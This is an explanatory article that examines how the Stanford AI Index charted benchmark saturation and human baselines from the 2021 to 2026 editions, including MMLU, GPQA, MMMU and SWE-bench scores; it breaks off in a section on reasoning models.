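# The Stanford AI Index's charts of benchmark saturation, 2021 to 2025 editions

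## How the AI Index reported benchmark saturation, edition by edition

The AI Index is a yearly report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It began within the One Hundred Year Study on AI, and a steering committee from universities and companies oversees it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) was the fifth edition. Its co-directors, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, meant it for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. Most of those readers will never test an AI system themselves, so they depend on the technical performance chapter, which collects the year's best scores and plots many of them as line charts.

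Each edition is named for the year it came out and mostly covers the year before. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) therefore mostly covers 2024, though it includes scores up to mid-February 2025.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of over 14 million labelled images. A system names the main object in each test picture, and its score is the share it gets right. Since the pictures and the rule stay the same, researchers can compare this year's score with one from ten years ago. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, which is the score their makers attribute to people. Eventually the best systems get nearly everything right, and the benchmark becomes saturated, meaning it no longer separates systems or shows progress.

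### Language tests run out, 2021 and 2022

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) said that natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with ordinary human language, "outruns its evaluation metrics". Its main example was SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks whose scores are averaged into a single number. Researchers had released SuperGLUE in May 2019 because AI systems had already overtaken its year-old predecessor, GLUE. By January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa model had scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, against 89.8 for people. The report noted that this higher average did not put AI ahead on every task, and predicted that SuperGLUE would soon need replacing too.

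The better evidence in that edition is about SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia articles. Its F1 score measures how much a system's answer overlaps with the correct one. On the first version, the best score rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human score of 91.22 in September 2018, which took 25 months. The second version added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but aren't, and the best score rose from 66.3 to the human level of about 89.5 in ten months. Both climbs started from nearly the same score, which makes this comparison fairer than most, although researchers working on the second version could build on methods developed for the first.

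In computer vision, the best ImageNet system ranked the correct label first for 90.2% of images, and the editors noted that scores on some of the largest vision tests had begun to flatten. They described three harder variants of ImageNet, one of which consisted largely of images that systems at the time consistently got wrong. They did not chart these variants, planning to wait a couple of years until enough groups had tried them to show a trend.

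Clark was blunter with reporters. Analytics India Magazine quoted him as saying, "We're running out of tests as fast as we can build them." VentureBeat's *Annual index finds AI is industrializing but needs better metrics and testing* reported the report's call for more benchmarks in vision, language and ethics. It also noted that Yoav Shoham, the Index's founding director, had doubted in 2019 whether narrow tasks were a good way to judge language models.

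A year later, the 2022 edition used a more cautious heading, "AI has not mastered complex language tasks, yet". It reported top scores of 91.0 on SuperGLUE and 95.7 and 93.2 on the two versions of SQuAD, all above the human scores. The SQuAD records had risen by only 0.4% and 0.2% in the year. The heading was based on aNLI (abductive natural language inference), a test in which systems pick the likelier explanation for a pair of observations. Humans still led on aNLI in 2021, but by only 1 percentage point, down from 9 in 2019. The edition also covered ReClor, a 2020 benchmark of logic questions from the American law school entrance exam, on which systems scored 91.8% on the easy set and 69.3% on the hard one.

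### Marginal gains and a clear-out, 2023 and 2024

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) moved saturation to the top of the chapter, where the first takeaway was "Performance saturation on traditional benchmarks". The widely repeated example was ImageNet, on which the best system had reached 91.0%, a gain of 0.1 percentage points in a year, compared with 27.7 points over the decade.

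In a broader comparison, the AI Index plotted relative improvement on 23 benchmarks, both since launch and in the last year. The median improvement was 42.4% since launch and 4% in the last year, and the yearly gain was below 5% on all but seven benchmarks.

Some of the slowdown behind that 4% is arithmetic, because a relative gain has to shrink as a score rises. A system at 91% can improve by at most about a tenth, even if it then gets every picture right. But the choice of benchmarks probably hid some of the slowdown. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview published with the report, steering committee member Vanessa Parli explained that the team had examined some 50 benchmarks and put just over 20 into the report. They left some out because those had hardly moved, including SQuAD, on which nobody had posted a new record. The median covers only the benchmarks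 in the report, and the full set of 50 had probably moved even less.

Parli thought researchers needed to reconsider what they wanted these tests to measure, because ChatGPT did well on several of them and still gave wrong answers when people used it. She and the editors both pointed to broader suites such as Stanford's HELM, which scores fairness and toxicity as well as accuracy, and BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 442 authors.

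In the 2023 edition, the editors wrote that benchmarks were saturating faster and faster, but the chart beside that sentence plots only the size of improvements, not how long each benchmark took to saturate. The SQuAD comparison from two years earlier is better evidence for this claim than anything on that page.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) responded to saturation by dropping benchmarks that had appeared in the 2023 edition. A table lists 15 of them, including ImageNet, SuperGLUE, aNLI, the visual question test VQA and three video tests from the Kinetics series. The table shows no improvement since 2022 on 12 of the 15. Results on the other three improved by 0.23% for Cityscapes (labelling street scenes), 1.54% for ImageNet and 1.90% for Kvasir-SEG (medical images). A footnote lists four more dropped benchmarks.

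ImageNet's 1.54% gain is relative and equals about 1.4 percentage points. The year before, ImageNet had improved by only 0.1 points and was used as the prime example of saturation, so a flat year apparently doesn't always mean that progress on a benchmark has stopped.

A chart next to the table shows year-on-year gains from 2013 to 2023 for six older tests. Most lines show large gains soon after launch and small ones later. The final labels range from 0.11% for SuperGLUE to 4.47% for Kinetics-400. The table gives no improvement for SuperGLUE, VQA or Kinetics-400, but the chart labels each with a positive number. This may be because some of the lines stop in an earlier year.

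The edition then lists 18 newly featured benchmarks in areas that earlier editions had barely covered, such as coding (HumanEval, SWE-bench), mathematics (GSM8K, MATH), hard general reasoning (MMMU, GPQA), planning, factual accuracy, and agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks over several steps. Thirteen of the 18 dated from 2023, the year the edition described, so the 2021 plan to let a test mature for a couple of years before charting it no longer applied. One new benchmark, the Chatbot Arena Leaderboard, works differently. People compare two models' answers and vote, and their votes determine each model's rating. There is no perfect score, so systems can bunch together but cannot reach a maximum.

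### What counts as saturated

In a footnote to the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI's editors also tried to define "saturation" by distinguishing two reasons scores plateau. Scores can be so close to perfect that little improvement is possible, which is the sense the editors intended. Scores can also stall because the problem is hard and nobody knows how to do better.

The 2022 edition has good examples of the second kind. In Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a system answers a question about a film still and then picks the reason for its answer. The best score was 72.0, against a human score of 85, and progress had slowed enough that Stanford HAI suggested new techniques might be needed. On ActivityNet's localization task, which asks a system to find and name activities in long videos, the top score was 44.7% and the yearly gains were shrinking. On a chart of yearly improvement, both tests look like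 SQuAD, so readers need the scores themselves to see the difference.

The 2024 AI Index said that stagnation on a benchmark might mean that AI capabilities had plateaued or that researchers had moved on to harder problems, but it did not say which explanation applied to which benchmark. Some of the dropped benchmarks were clearly not saturated in the first sense, because their top scores were well below the maximum. Procgen, a set of video games that tests whether an agent's skills carry over to new levels, was one of the four in the footnote, and the 2023 edition had given its best score as 0.57 on a normalized scale. Celeb-DF, a test of spotting faked videos, was dropped with a top score of 78 out of 100. The footnote lists saturation, a lack of new records and a shift in research attention as possible reasons for dropping benchmarks, without saying which applied to which test. So it would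 be a mistake to report the number of dropped benchmarks as the number of tests that AI has beaten.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines saturation as scores so high that a test can no longer distinguish between models. This definition compares models at one moment, whereas the 2023 and 2024 charts track scores over the years. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, is an example. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, scored 1% apart on the original exam. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options per question, the gap was 9%, which showed a difference between the models that the original exam no longer registered.

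The two definitions usually apply to the same tests, because models that score near the ceiling must also score close to one another, but not always. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reported results on tax, mortgage, finance and law tests where the top 15 models were as little as 3 points apart, with scores ranging between 60% and 90%. At the lower end of that range, models still have plenty of room to improve, and their scores are close because the models have kept pace with each other. A benchmark is saturated in the strict sense only if top scores are near the ceiling and, as a result, there is no useful spread between systems.

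### New tests with low opening scores, 2025 and 2026

The 2025 edition opens its technical chapter with the sentence "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever", which is very different from the 2023 edition's opening. As support, it cites large one-year gains on MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench, tests from 2023 that first appeared in the Index in the 2024 edition.

Further down the list of highlights, Stanford HAI also named MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval as saturated. GSM8K (school-level word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks) had been on the Index's list of newly featured benchmarks a year earlier, in 2024, though both dated from 2021.

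For replacements the editors turned to tests on which AI did badly:

- Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level academic test across dozens of subjects, where the top system scored 8.80%.
- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, of which systems solved 2%.
- BigCodeBench, a programming test with a success rate of 35.5%, against 97% for people.

SQuAD 2.0 opened at 66 in 2018, whereas Humanity's Last Exam opened below 10 because its makers built it to be hard for AI. The low score mostly reflects how they chose the questions and is little evidence of how capable AI as a whole was in 2024. It also left room for very large gains. In the 2026 edition, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam is 38.3%, about 30 points higher than a year earlier, and the chapter uses that rise as its first example.

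Set side by side, the opening highlights of the four most recent chapters look like this:

| Edition | Opening highlight of the technical chapter | Evidence the editors gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "Performance saturation on traditional benchmarks" | Small yearly gains (median 4%, relative) |
| 2024 | "AI beats humans on some tasks, but not on all" | Human baselines passed in image and language tests, not in competition mathematics or planning |
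| 2025 | "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever" | One-year gains on three tests from 2023 |
| 2026 | "AI capability is outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it" | 30 points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam |

The contrast between the first and third rows is poor evidence that AI progress nearly stopped in 2022 and then accelerated. In 2023 the editors were mostly measuring tests late in their useful life, and in 2025 they were measuring tests in their first full year. The editors' 2024 chart shows that benchmarks tend to give big gains early and small ones later, so a switch to younger tests would raise the yearly figures even if AI had improved at a constant rate. The units also changed, from relative percentages to percentage points. These differences don't make the newer gains unreal, but they make it hard to compare them with the earlier ones.

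The Index's own past data also gives reason to question the phrase "faster than ever." In 2018 and 2019, systems took ten months to reach the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0 after its launch. A fair test of the phrase would compare the time from launch to human parity across many old and new benchmarks, but the chapter highlights only give gains over a single calendar year.

The 2026 headline is also slightly stronger than its evidence supports. In the highlights, Stanford HAI wrote that evaluations meant to last for years now saturate in months. Later in the same chapter, the editors wrote that harder tests often stay useful for only a few years, which is nearly what they had written the year before. Humanity's Last Exam, at 38.3%, was not saturated by either of their definitions. Its scores were rising very fast, and a benchmark is arguably most informative when that is happening.

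### Where the scores come from

The Index team gathers most of these scores from other people. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI listed its sources as leaderboards (public rankings of results on a test), the public repositories Papers With Code and RankedAGI, and companies' papers, blog posts and product releases. The editors said they assume that company-reported scores are accurate.

The editors gave reasons to doubt company-reported scores in the same section. When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it reported an MMLU score obtained with a prompting method other developers did not use. Outside researchers had also documented models that did worse in independent tests than in their makers' announcements. The editors may have had little choice but to use company figures, since these are often the only ones available for a new model. But the resulting error is probably upward, because the line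 plots the highest score available each year. If some companies measure more generously than others, their scores will tend to be the ones plotted.

Papers With Code was the key source for the older benchmarks. This free site linked research papers to their software and kept tables of the best result for each test. The ImageNet charts in the 2021 and 2023 editions both cite it. According to Coursera, the online course company, it held more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) reports that Meta, which owned the site, retired it in July 2025, and that the address now leads to a feed of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The leaderboards are gone, though an archive of the old data remains public. CodeSOTA is promoting itself as the successor, so it has an interest in this account, but Coursera gives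 the same month for the closure.

No single site had clearly taken over by mid-2026. Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, described his attempt at a revival, in which AI agents read papers and build the leaderboards while he checks the results. He had so far covered only prominent papers that he already knew held records. Hugging Face also lists a mirror of paperswithcode.co among its hosted applications. The line for a test like ImageNet or VQA can now also be flat because nobody updates the leaderboard, even if a paper has reported a better score.

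The 2026 edition names neither Papers With Code nor RankedAGI in its general account of sources, and it keeps the assumption about company scores. Its chart notes cite the research group Epoch AI for GPQA; the testing company Vals.ai for MMMU; the Arena site (formerly Chatbot Arena) for human votes; and the benchmarks' own leaderboards for much of the rest. Some of these sources use more consistent test conditions than company announcements do. For its chart of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of software repair tasks, Stanford HAI used only results from models run in the same scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and take several steps. This makes models within one edition easier to compare but makes comparison across editions harder, because a 2024 record from a company's own set-up and a 2026 record from a shared set-up can differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

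## Performance as a percentage of the human baseline

The best-known chart in the AI Index, "Select AI Index technical performance benchmarks vs. human performance", shows human performance as a horizontal line at 100% and each benchmark as a curve rising towards it. Stanford HAI published the chart in the 2024 edition and updated it in 2025 and 2026.

The chart apparently first appeared in 2024. In the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI drew human baselines on the separate charts for tests like VQA and SuperGLUE. The edition's only chart covering many benchmarks showed percentage improvements, and Stanford HAI warned in a footnote against comparing the benchmarks with one another. The technical chapter of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* had an earlier version of the idea in a section called "Human Level Performance Milestones", though early editions treated it as a list of occasions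 when AI had matched people at some task. A more similar chart, made outside the Index in 2021, showed benchmark after benchmark rising to human level. It is described in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 post by Douwe Kiela and three co-authors, and an article in *Science* later reused it.

The Index's formula is simple:

relative score = (best AI score of the year ÷ human baseline) × 100

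The 2025 edition has the numbers needed to do the calculation for four of the lines. The last two columns of the table give the highest relative score the benchmark allows and the number of mistakes AI makes for every 100 that people make. These two columns are not in the Index.

| Benchmark | Best AI score | Human baseline | Relative score | Highest possible | AI errors per 100 human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
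| MMLU | 92.3% | 89.8% | 102.8% | 111.4% | 75 |
| MATH | 97.9% | 90% | 108.8% | 111.1% | 21 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 81.3% | 107.9% | 123.0% | 66 |
| MMMU | 78.2% | 82.6% | 94.7% | 121.1% | 125 |

GPQA Diamond is the hardest subset of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. MMMU consists of college-level questions that combine text with images such as charts and diagrams.

A relative score of 102.8% means that AI scored 2.8% higher than the human baseline, which on MMLU is a lead of 2.5 percentage points. Stanford HAI took the 97.9% MATH score from a model released in January 2025, although the chart ends in 2024. Using the 94.8% that OpenAI's o1 scored in 2024 would lower the relative score to 105.3%.

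### What the scale does to the lines

Since no system can score above 100% on these tests, a score relative to the human baseline can't exceed 100% divided by that baseline. The limit is 111.4% on MMLU and 105.4% on ImageNet, where the usual human baseline is 94.9%. Every line therefore has to flatten soon after it passes the human line, however good AI becomes, and readers could easily mistake this for AI systems stalling once they catch up with people. The limit also varies between tests. MATH and GPQA Diamond end up about one point apart on the chart, but MATH is almost at its maximum, while GPQA Diamond is still 15 points below its own.

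The bottom of the scale has a similar problem. GPQA questions have four answer options, so random guessing gets 25% right on average, which is 31% of the human baseline. RoBERTa, one of the first models tested on MMLU, scored 27.9% in 2019. That is a relative score of 31%, only three points above the 28% that guessing would have produced. On MATH, a system has to produce the answer itself, so guessing earns almost nothing, and the first score of 6.9% becomes a relative score of 8%. The MMLU line therefore starts much higher than the MATH line largely because of guessing.

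The scale also hides how often systems make mistakes. On MATH, the human baseline implies 10 errors per 100 problems, and the best model made about 2. On GPQA Diamond, the experts got 18.7% of questions wrong and the best model 12.3%. The relative scores are almost the same, although the best model's error rate was nearly four-fifths below the human rate on MATH and about a third below it on GPQA Diamond. The error rate is usually more useful for deciding whether to rely on a system.

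Kiela and his co-authors at Contextual AI used a different formula that also fixes the bottom of the scale. They set the best score in the benchmark's original paper at −1 and the human score at 0, and calculated other scores as (score − human) ÷ |start − human|. On MMMU, GPT-4V was an early leader with 56.8%. With that as the starting score, the 2024 record becomes (78.2 − 82.6) ÷ 25.8, or −0.17, meaning AI had closed 83% of the gap. The same model scores 94.7% on the Index's scale, which makes people's remaining lead look smaller.

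This method accounts for guessing, because the starting score already includes any points gained by guessing. However, the result depends on which system the benchmark's makers happened to test first. If that system was already close to human level, a gain of a few points would look very large.

### Who the humans were

All the lines share one human baseline at 100%, but the people behind it are very different from test to test.

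The human baseline for ImageNet is essentially one person's score. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues (2015), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, reported the results of two annotators who gave five guesses for each picture, as the systems did. The first was Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong, which gives the baseline of 94.9%. The second labelled 258 images and got 12% wrong. The test has 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a person's score depends heavily on how long they study the list.

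*SuperGLUE* (Alex Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a human baseline of 89.8. Some of the human scores behind it came from earlier papers, and the rest came from crowdworkers who were paid to answer samples of the test questions after a short training phase. Simone Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, objected that systems and people had often answered different sets of questions, with the human sets much smaller. They also found errors in the reference answers. The best SuperGLUE score in the 2023 edition was 91.3, or 101.7% of the human baseline, and these problems could easily account for a lead that small.

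MMLU's human baseline is also 89.8%, by coincidence, but it is an estimate, not a score that any group of people achieved. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) describes a test built partly from real exams. The estimate uses the 95th-percentile score of human test-takers where those results were available, and what the paper calls an educated guess elsewhere. Crowdworkers who took the test scored 34.5%. The MMLU line compares AI with an imaginary panel of top candidates, one for each of 57 subjects, which is a much higher standard than any single person could meet.

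For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students an hour to solve 20 MATH problems without a calculator. The students scored 40%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 90% and 90%. The lowest score came from a student who disliked mathematics, and one of the two highest came from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The chart uses 90% as the human baseline. With only 20 problems, a score of 18 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of anywhere between about 70% and 97%. The best AI score, 97.9%, is above that range, so the claim that AI has passed this baseline is fairly safe, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

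The way questions were chosen for GPQA Diamond affects its human baseline. For *GPQA*, David Rein and colleagues (2023) had each question answered by two experts, who had or were working towards a PhD in the field, and by three skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. For the Diamond subset, they kept questions where the experts agreed with the question's author and most of the non-experts were wrong. They also included some questions that an expert got wrong but later accepted as sound, so the experts' score is 81.3% rather than 100%.

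New experts would probably score below the 81.3% baseline on Diamond, because the same expert answers were used both to select the questions and to calculate the baseline. Experts scored 65% on the whole collection, 72.5% on the main set and 81.3% on Diamond. Their scores rose because each smaller set left out more of the questions they had missed. Meanwhile, the non-experts' score fell from 34% to about 22%, which is worse than guessing and would be very odd without the selection. The one test with new experts that I'd put weight on also points to a lower baseline. OpenAI recruited PhD-level experts for its announcement of o1, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), and they scored 69.7%. Against that baseline, the best AI score of 87.7% becomes 126% instead of 107.9%.

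MMMU is the only one of these tests for which the Index mentions several levels of human expert. For *MMMU*, Xiang Yue and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 final-year college students, three for each of 30 subjects, who could use textbooks but not the internet. The low, medium and high results were 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6%, and the chart uses the medium one. These "experts" were undergraduates, whereas the experts for GPQA, the neighbouring line on the chart, had or were pursuing doctorates.

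### When the crossing moves

On MMMU, the best model of 2024 reached 102.6% of the human baseline if the baseline is the low expert score, and 88.3% if it is the high one. With the medium score, models first passed the baseline in 2025, when OpenAI reported a score of 82.9% for its o3 model. On MATH, the best score of 2023 was 84.3%, which is 93.7% of the medallist's score but 112% of the 75% achieved by the better of two students who liked mathematics. If the baseline is the score of the student who disliked mathematics, models passed it in 2022, when Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%.

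| Benchmark | Human score | Whose score it is | Year AI passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (five guesses) | 88.0% | Second annotator | 2013 |
| ImageNet (five guesses) | 94.9% | First annotator | 2015 |
| MMLU | 34.5% | Crowdworkers | 2020 |
| MMLU | 89.8% | Estimate for top candidates | 2023 |
| MATH | 40% | Student who disliked mathematics | 2022 |
| MATH | 75% | Student who liked mathematics | 2023 |
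| MATH | 90% | Olympiad medallist | 2024 |
| MMMU | 76.2% | Low expert score | 2024 |
| MMMU | 82.6% | Medium expert score | 2025 |

Whether AI passed the human baseline on MMLU in 2023 also depends on which AI score is used. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0%, 0.2 points above the baseline, with an unusual prompting method whose use the Index later criticised. With the standard method it scored 83.7%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, both below the baseline.

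Different editions of the Index give different dates for when AI passed the human baseline. In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI wrote that AI passed people in basic reading comprehension in 2017 and in natural language inference in 2021. But in the 2021 edition it dated the reading comprehension crossing, on SQuAD 1.1, to September 2018, and in the 2023 edition it wrote that AI did not pass the human baseline on aNLI, a natural language inference benchmark, until 2022. Later corrections to the data or a different scoring measure could explain the differences. Either way, a crossing date on this chart is uncertain by at least a year.

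In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found widespread shortcomings. Drawing on the social sciences, where researchers have studied how to measure people for much longer, they recommend deciding which population the baseline should represent, recruiting enough people from it, and giving them the same questions as the AI system under comparable conditions, including time and effort. They also recommend reporting the uncertainty and describing who took part. By these standards, a baseline of one medallist and 20 problems would be anecdotal. Hendrycks and colleagues presented it as little more than that, but the Index plotted it as a line.

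Good baselines are expensive, though, particularly when the participants have to be experts, and there is a reasonable case for keeping a rough common scale in the meantime. Dividing by a human score allows one chart to show tests that use different measures, including accuracy, word overlap and averages over several tasks. Anyone can also check or redo the calculation with two numbers, as in the table above. The broad order of events is the same whichever baseline is used: AI passed people on ImageNet between 2013 and 2015, and on the other three tests between 2020 and 2025. That order partly reflects when each test came out, since MATH, for example, didn't exist before 2021. Drawing the human baseline as a band, from the lowest to the highest published score, would keep most of these advantages at no extra cost. For MMMU, the band would run from 92% to 107% of the medium score.

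### Which benchmarks are on the chart

The 2024 chart has nine lines: ImageNet, VQA, VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning), SuperGLUE, aNLI, both versions of SQuAD, MATH and MMLU. In 2025, Stanford HAI removed VCR, aNLI and SQuAD 1.1 and added GPQA Diamond and MMMU, leaving eight. In the accompanying text, Stanford HAI refers to "eight AI benchmarks corresponding to 11 tasks", but the 11 is probably an editing slip, since the team also says it picked one benchmark per task and the chart labels eight. The next page lists the earlier gap between AI and people on MATH as 0.3 points, but it was 5.7 points according to the scores in the 2024 edition.

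VCR, which the 2025 chart drops, was one of only two tests that the 2024 edition showed below the human baseline; the other was MATH. A model matched the human score of 85.0 in July 2024, so the VCR line would have risen from 89% in 2022 to 96% in 2023 and then to 100%. Dropping VCR therefore did not hide a test on which humans still led, and the 2025 chapter still reports its results elsewhere.

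The change of benchmarks makes recent progress look much faster in the 2025 chart than it would have with the old selection. The chart drops VCR, on which AI took about six years to reach the human baseline. It adds GPQA Diamond and MMMU, where relative scores rose in a single year from 48% to 108% and from 72% to 95%, respectively.

The editors could also have chosen tests that would have made AI look worse. On BigCodeBench, which is in the same chapter, the human score was 97%, and the best AI result was 56.1% on the full set and 35.5% on the hard subset. Its line would therefore have ended at 58% or 37% of the human baseline, depending on the version. Next to the 2025 chart, Stanford HAI wrote that very few task categories were left in which people surpassed AI. That fits the chart's eight lines, of which only MMMU ended below 100%, but it is less well supported as a claim about tasks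 in general.

In 2026, Stanford HAI kept all eight lines and added three, for AIME, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. AIME is a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad. The edition puts SWE-bench Verified close to 100% of the human baseline in 2025. OSWorld tests whether a system can carry out tasks on a computer on its own. AI scored 66.3% on it, about 92% of the score that Tianbao Xie and colleagues (2024) measured in *OSWorld* for computer science students who didn't know the software. SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld are closer to ordinary work than most of the older tests, but the editors caution that the chart covers only tasks suited to structured evaluation and may miss much of what real-world use requires.

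The chart also still includes ImageNet, VQA and SuperGLUE, two years after the editors dropped them from the rest of the chapter. Their lines have been above 100% for years and can barely rise further, but they make the top of the chart look fuller.

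## The one-year gains on MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench

Stanford HAI opened the technical chapter of the 2025 edition with one-year gains of 18.8 percentage points on MMMU, 48.9 on GPQA and 67.3 on SWE-bench. For each benchmark, the table also shows the later score divided by the earlier one and the share of errors that disappeared.

| Test | Best score, 2023 | Best score, 2024 | Gain in points | Ratio | Errors removed |
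|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 59.4% (Gemini) | 78.2% (o1) | 18.8 | 1.3 | 46% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (GPT-4) | 87.7% (o3) | 48.9 | 2.3 | 80% |
| SWE-bench | 4.4% (system not named) | 71.7% (o3) | 67.3 | 16.3 | 70% |

SWE-bench has the largest gain in points and by far the largest ratio of new score to old, but GPQA removed the largest share of its errors. MMMU is last on all three measures. It started highest and could have gained at most 40.6 points, but the share of errors removed, in the last column, accounts for that limit.

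The ratio means little for SWE-bench because the starting score is so close to zero. In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI gave the best 2023 score as 4.8%, and using that figure would cut the ratio from 16.3 to 14.9 while barely affecting the gain in points. GPQA's ratio is understated because random guessing earns about 25%, and subtracting that from both scores raises the ratio from 2.3 to 4.5. The share of errors removed stays at 80%, since allowing for guesses changes both error rates in the same proportion.

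### The MMMU and GPQA scores

MMMU has about 11,500 questions in six fields, including business, medicine and engineering. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The Index plots scores on the 900-question validation set.

The MMMU comparison is the fairest of the three. The test and the scoring rule stayed the same, the models needed no special software, and their release dates were almost exactly a year apart. Google launched Gemini on December 6, 2023, and OpenAI released the full version of o1 on December 5, 2024. With 900 questions, chance could move either score by about three points, far less than the gain.

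GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in subjects like biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote them so that a web search would not easily give the answer. The Index uses the 198 questions of the Diamond subset, again scored by the share correct. The 48.9-point gain is the difference between GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, months before GPQA existed, and o3, which it announced in December 2024. That gain spans 21 months, compared with one year for MMMU, but at about 28 points a year it is still faster.

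### Where the 4.4% on SWE-bench came from

SWE-bench tests whether AI can fix real software. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. For each problem, a system gets the project's code and the text of the original bug report or request, and it has to edit the code. To get credit, the edited code must pass two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the edit has not broken anything else.

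OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of these problems were nearly impossible. One was based on a report that a program ignored a certain setting. The hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the AI system could not see. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three checking each one. It threw out 68.3% of them, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests, and in August 2024 it published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

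According to the 2025 edition, its SWE-bench charts report Verified scores, and o3's 71.7% is one. But Verified did not exist in 2023, so the 4.4% for 2023 can't be a Verified score published that year. It also doesn't match the 2024 edition, which credits Anthropic's Claude 2 with 4.8% on the full set of 2,294 problems. For that result, Claude 2 was given a list of the files that needed changing. When a search program picked the files instead, Claude 2 scored 1.96%.

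The 4.4% is most likely Claude 2's score with the search program, recounted on the 500 Verified problems. Those problems are all part of the original set, so anyone with the 2023 answers could do the recount. Going from 1.96% to 4.4% multiplies the score by 2.2, which is close to the change OpenAI found when it ran its GPT-4o model on both sets. That score rose from 16% to 33.2%, or 2.1 times as high. The 4.4% can't come from SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 problems, because 13 correct answers would give 4.3% and 14 would give 4.7%. But it could be an unexplained score on the full set, since 101 correct answers out of 2,294 also round to 4.4%.

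If the recount explanation is right, both scores are for the same 500 problems, but they still differ in the scaffold. The SWE-bench team describes its first system, which scored 1.96% in October 2023, as a retrieval baseline, in which a search program supplied some files and the model wrote a fix from them. The team later built SWE-agent, which it calls the first AI agent for software engineering, so the 2023 score almost certainly came from a model without an agent scaffold.

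An agent can test its own fix, which gives it an obvious advantage over a model that has to get the fix right from reading alone. Anthropic described an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that wrote a script to reproduce a bug, edited the code, and ran the script again to check the fix. It took 12 steps on that problem and more than 100 on some others.

### Scaffold, test subset and model

No published experiment changes one of these things at a time all the way from 4.4% to 71.7%, but there are partial comparisons.

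The scaffold has a very large effect on the score. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite with an early retrieval system and 28.3% with a later scaffold called CodeR. Both scores are for the same problems and what OpenAI treats as the same model.

The choice of problems also affects scores, as GPT-4o's doubled score shows. Verified contains fewer long problems, and under 10% would take an experienced developer more than an hour. But OpenAI found that scores were also higher on Verified within individual difficulty levels, which suggests that much of the increase came from removing unfair problems rather than hard ones. The gap between Lite and Verified is smaller. In the 2025 edition's chart, the December 2024 version of the agent Gru solves 48.7% of Lite and 57.0% of Verified.

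Better models probably account for most of what remains. In August 2024, GPT-4o with the best open-source scaffold that OpenAI tried solved 33.2% of Verified, and four months later o3 solved 71.7%. Some of that difference may come from the scaffold, because Stanford HAI did not describe the one o3 used. But good scaffolds seem to have performed similarly by then. Four of the leading Lite systems on the Index's chart have Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their names, and they scored between 40.7% and 44.7%. The chart leaves out weaker systems, so the full spread was wider.

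These effects can't be added together as if they were independent, because a scaffold helps only if the model can use it. But the GPT-4 result shows that 4.4% greatly understates what a 2023 model could do with software that nobody had yet written. The best score at the end of 2024 was about two and a half times GPT-4's 28.3%, compared with sixteen times the 4.4% baseline. Even the smaller multiple probably overstates the models' share of the gain a little, because Lite appears to be harder than Verified.

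A smaller issue is that developers have often left out some of the 500 problems, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes. Some of the problems don't run reliably on every computer system. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the 23 problems OpenAI left out all counted as failures, a score of 75% would fall to about 71.5%. A difference of that size can decide which company holds the record, but it is small next to a 67-point gain.

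### How much came from reasoning models

All three of the top scores in 2024 came from OpenAI's o1 and o3. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps and check their work before they answer. Researchers call this test-time compute because the extra computation happens when someone uses the model rather than during training.

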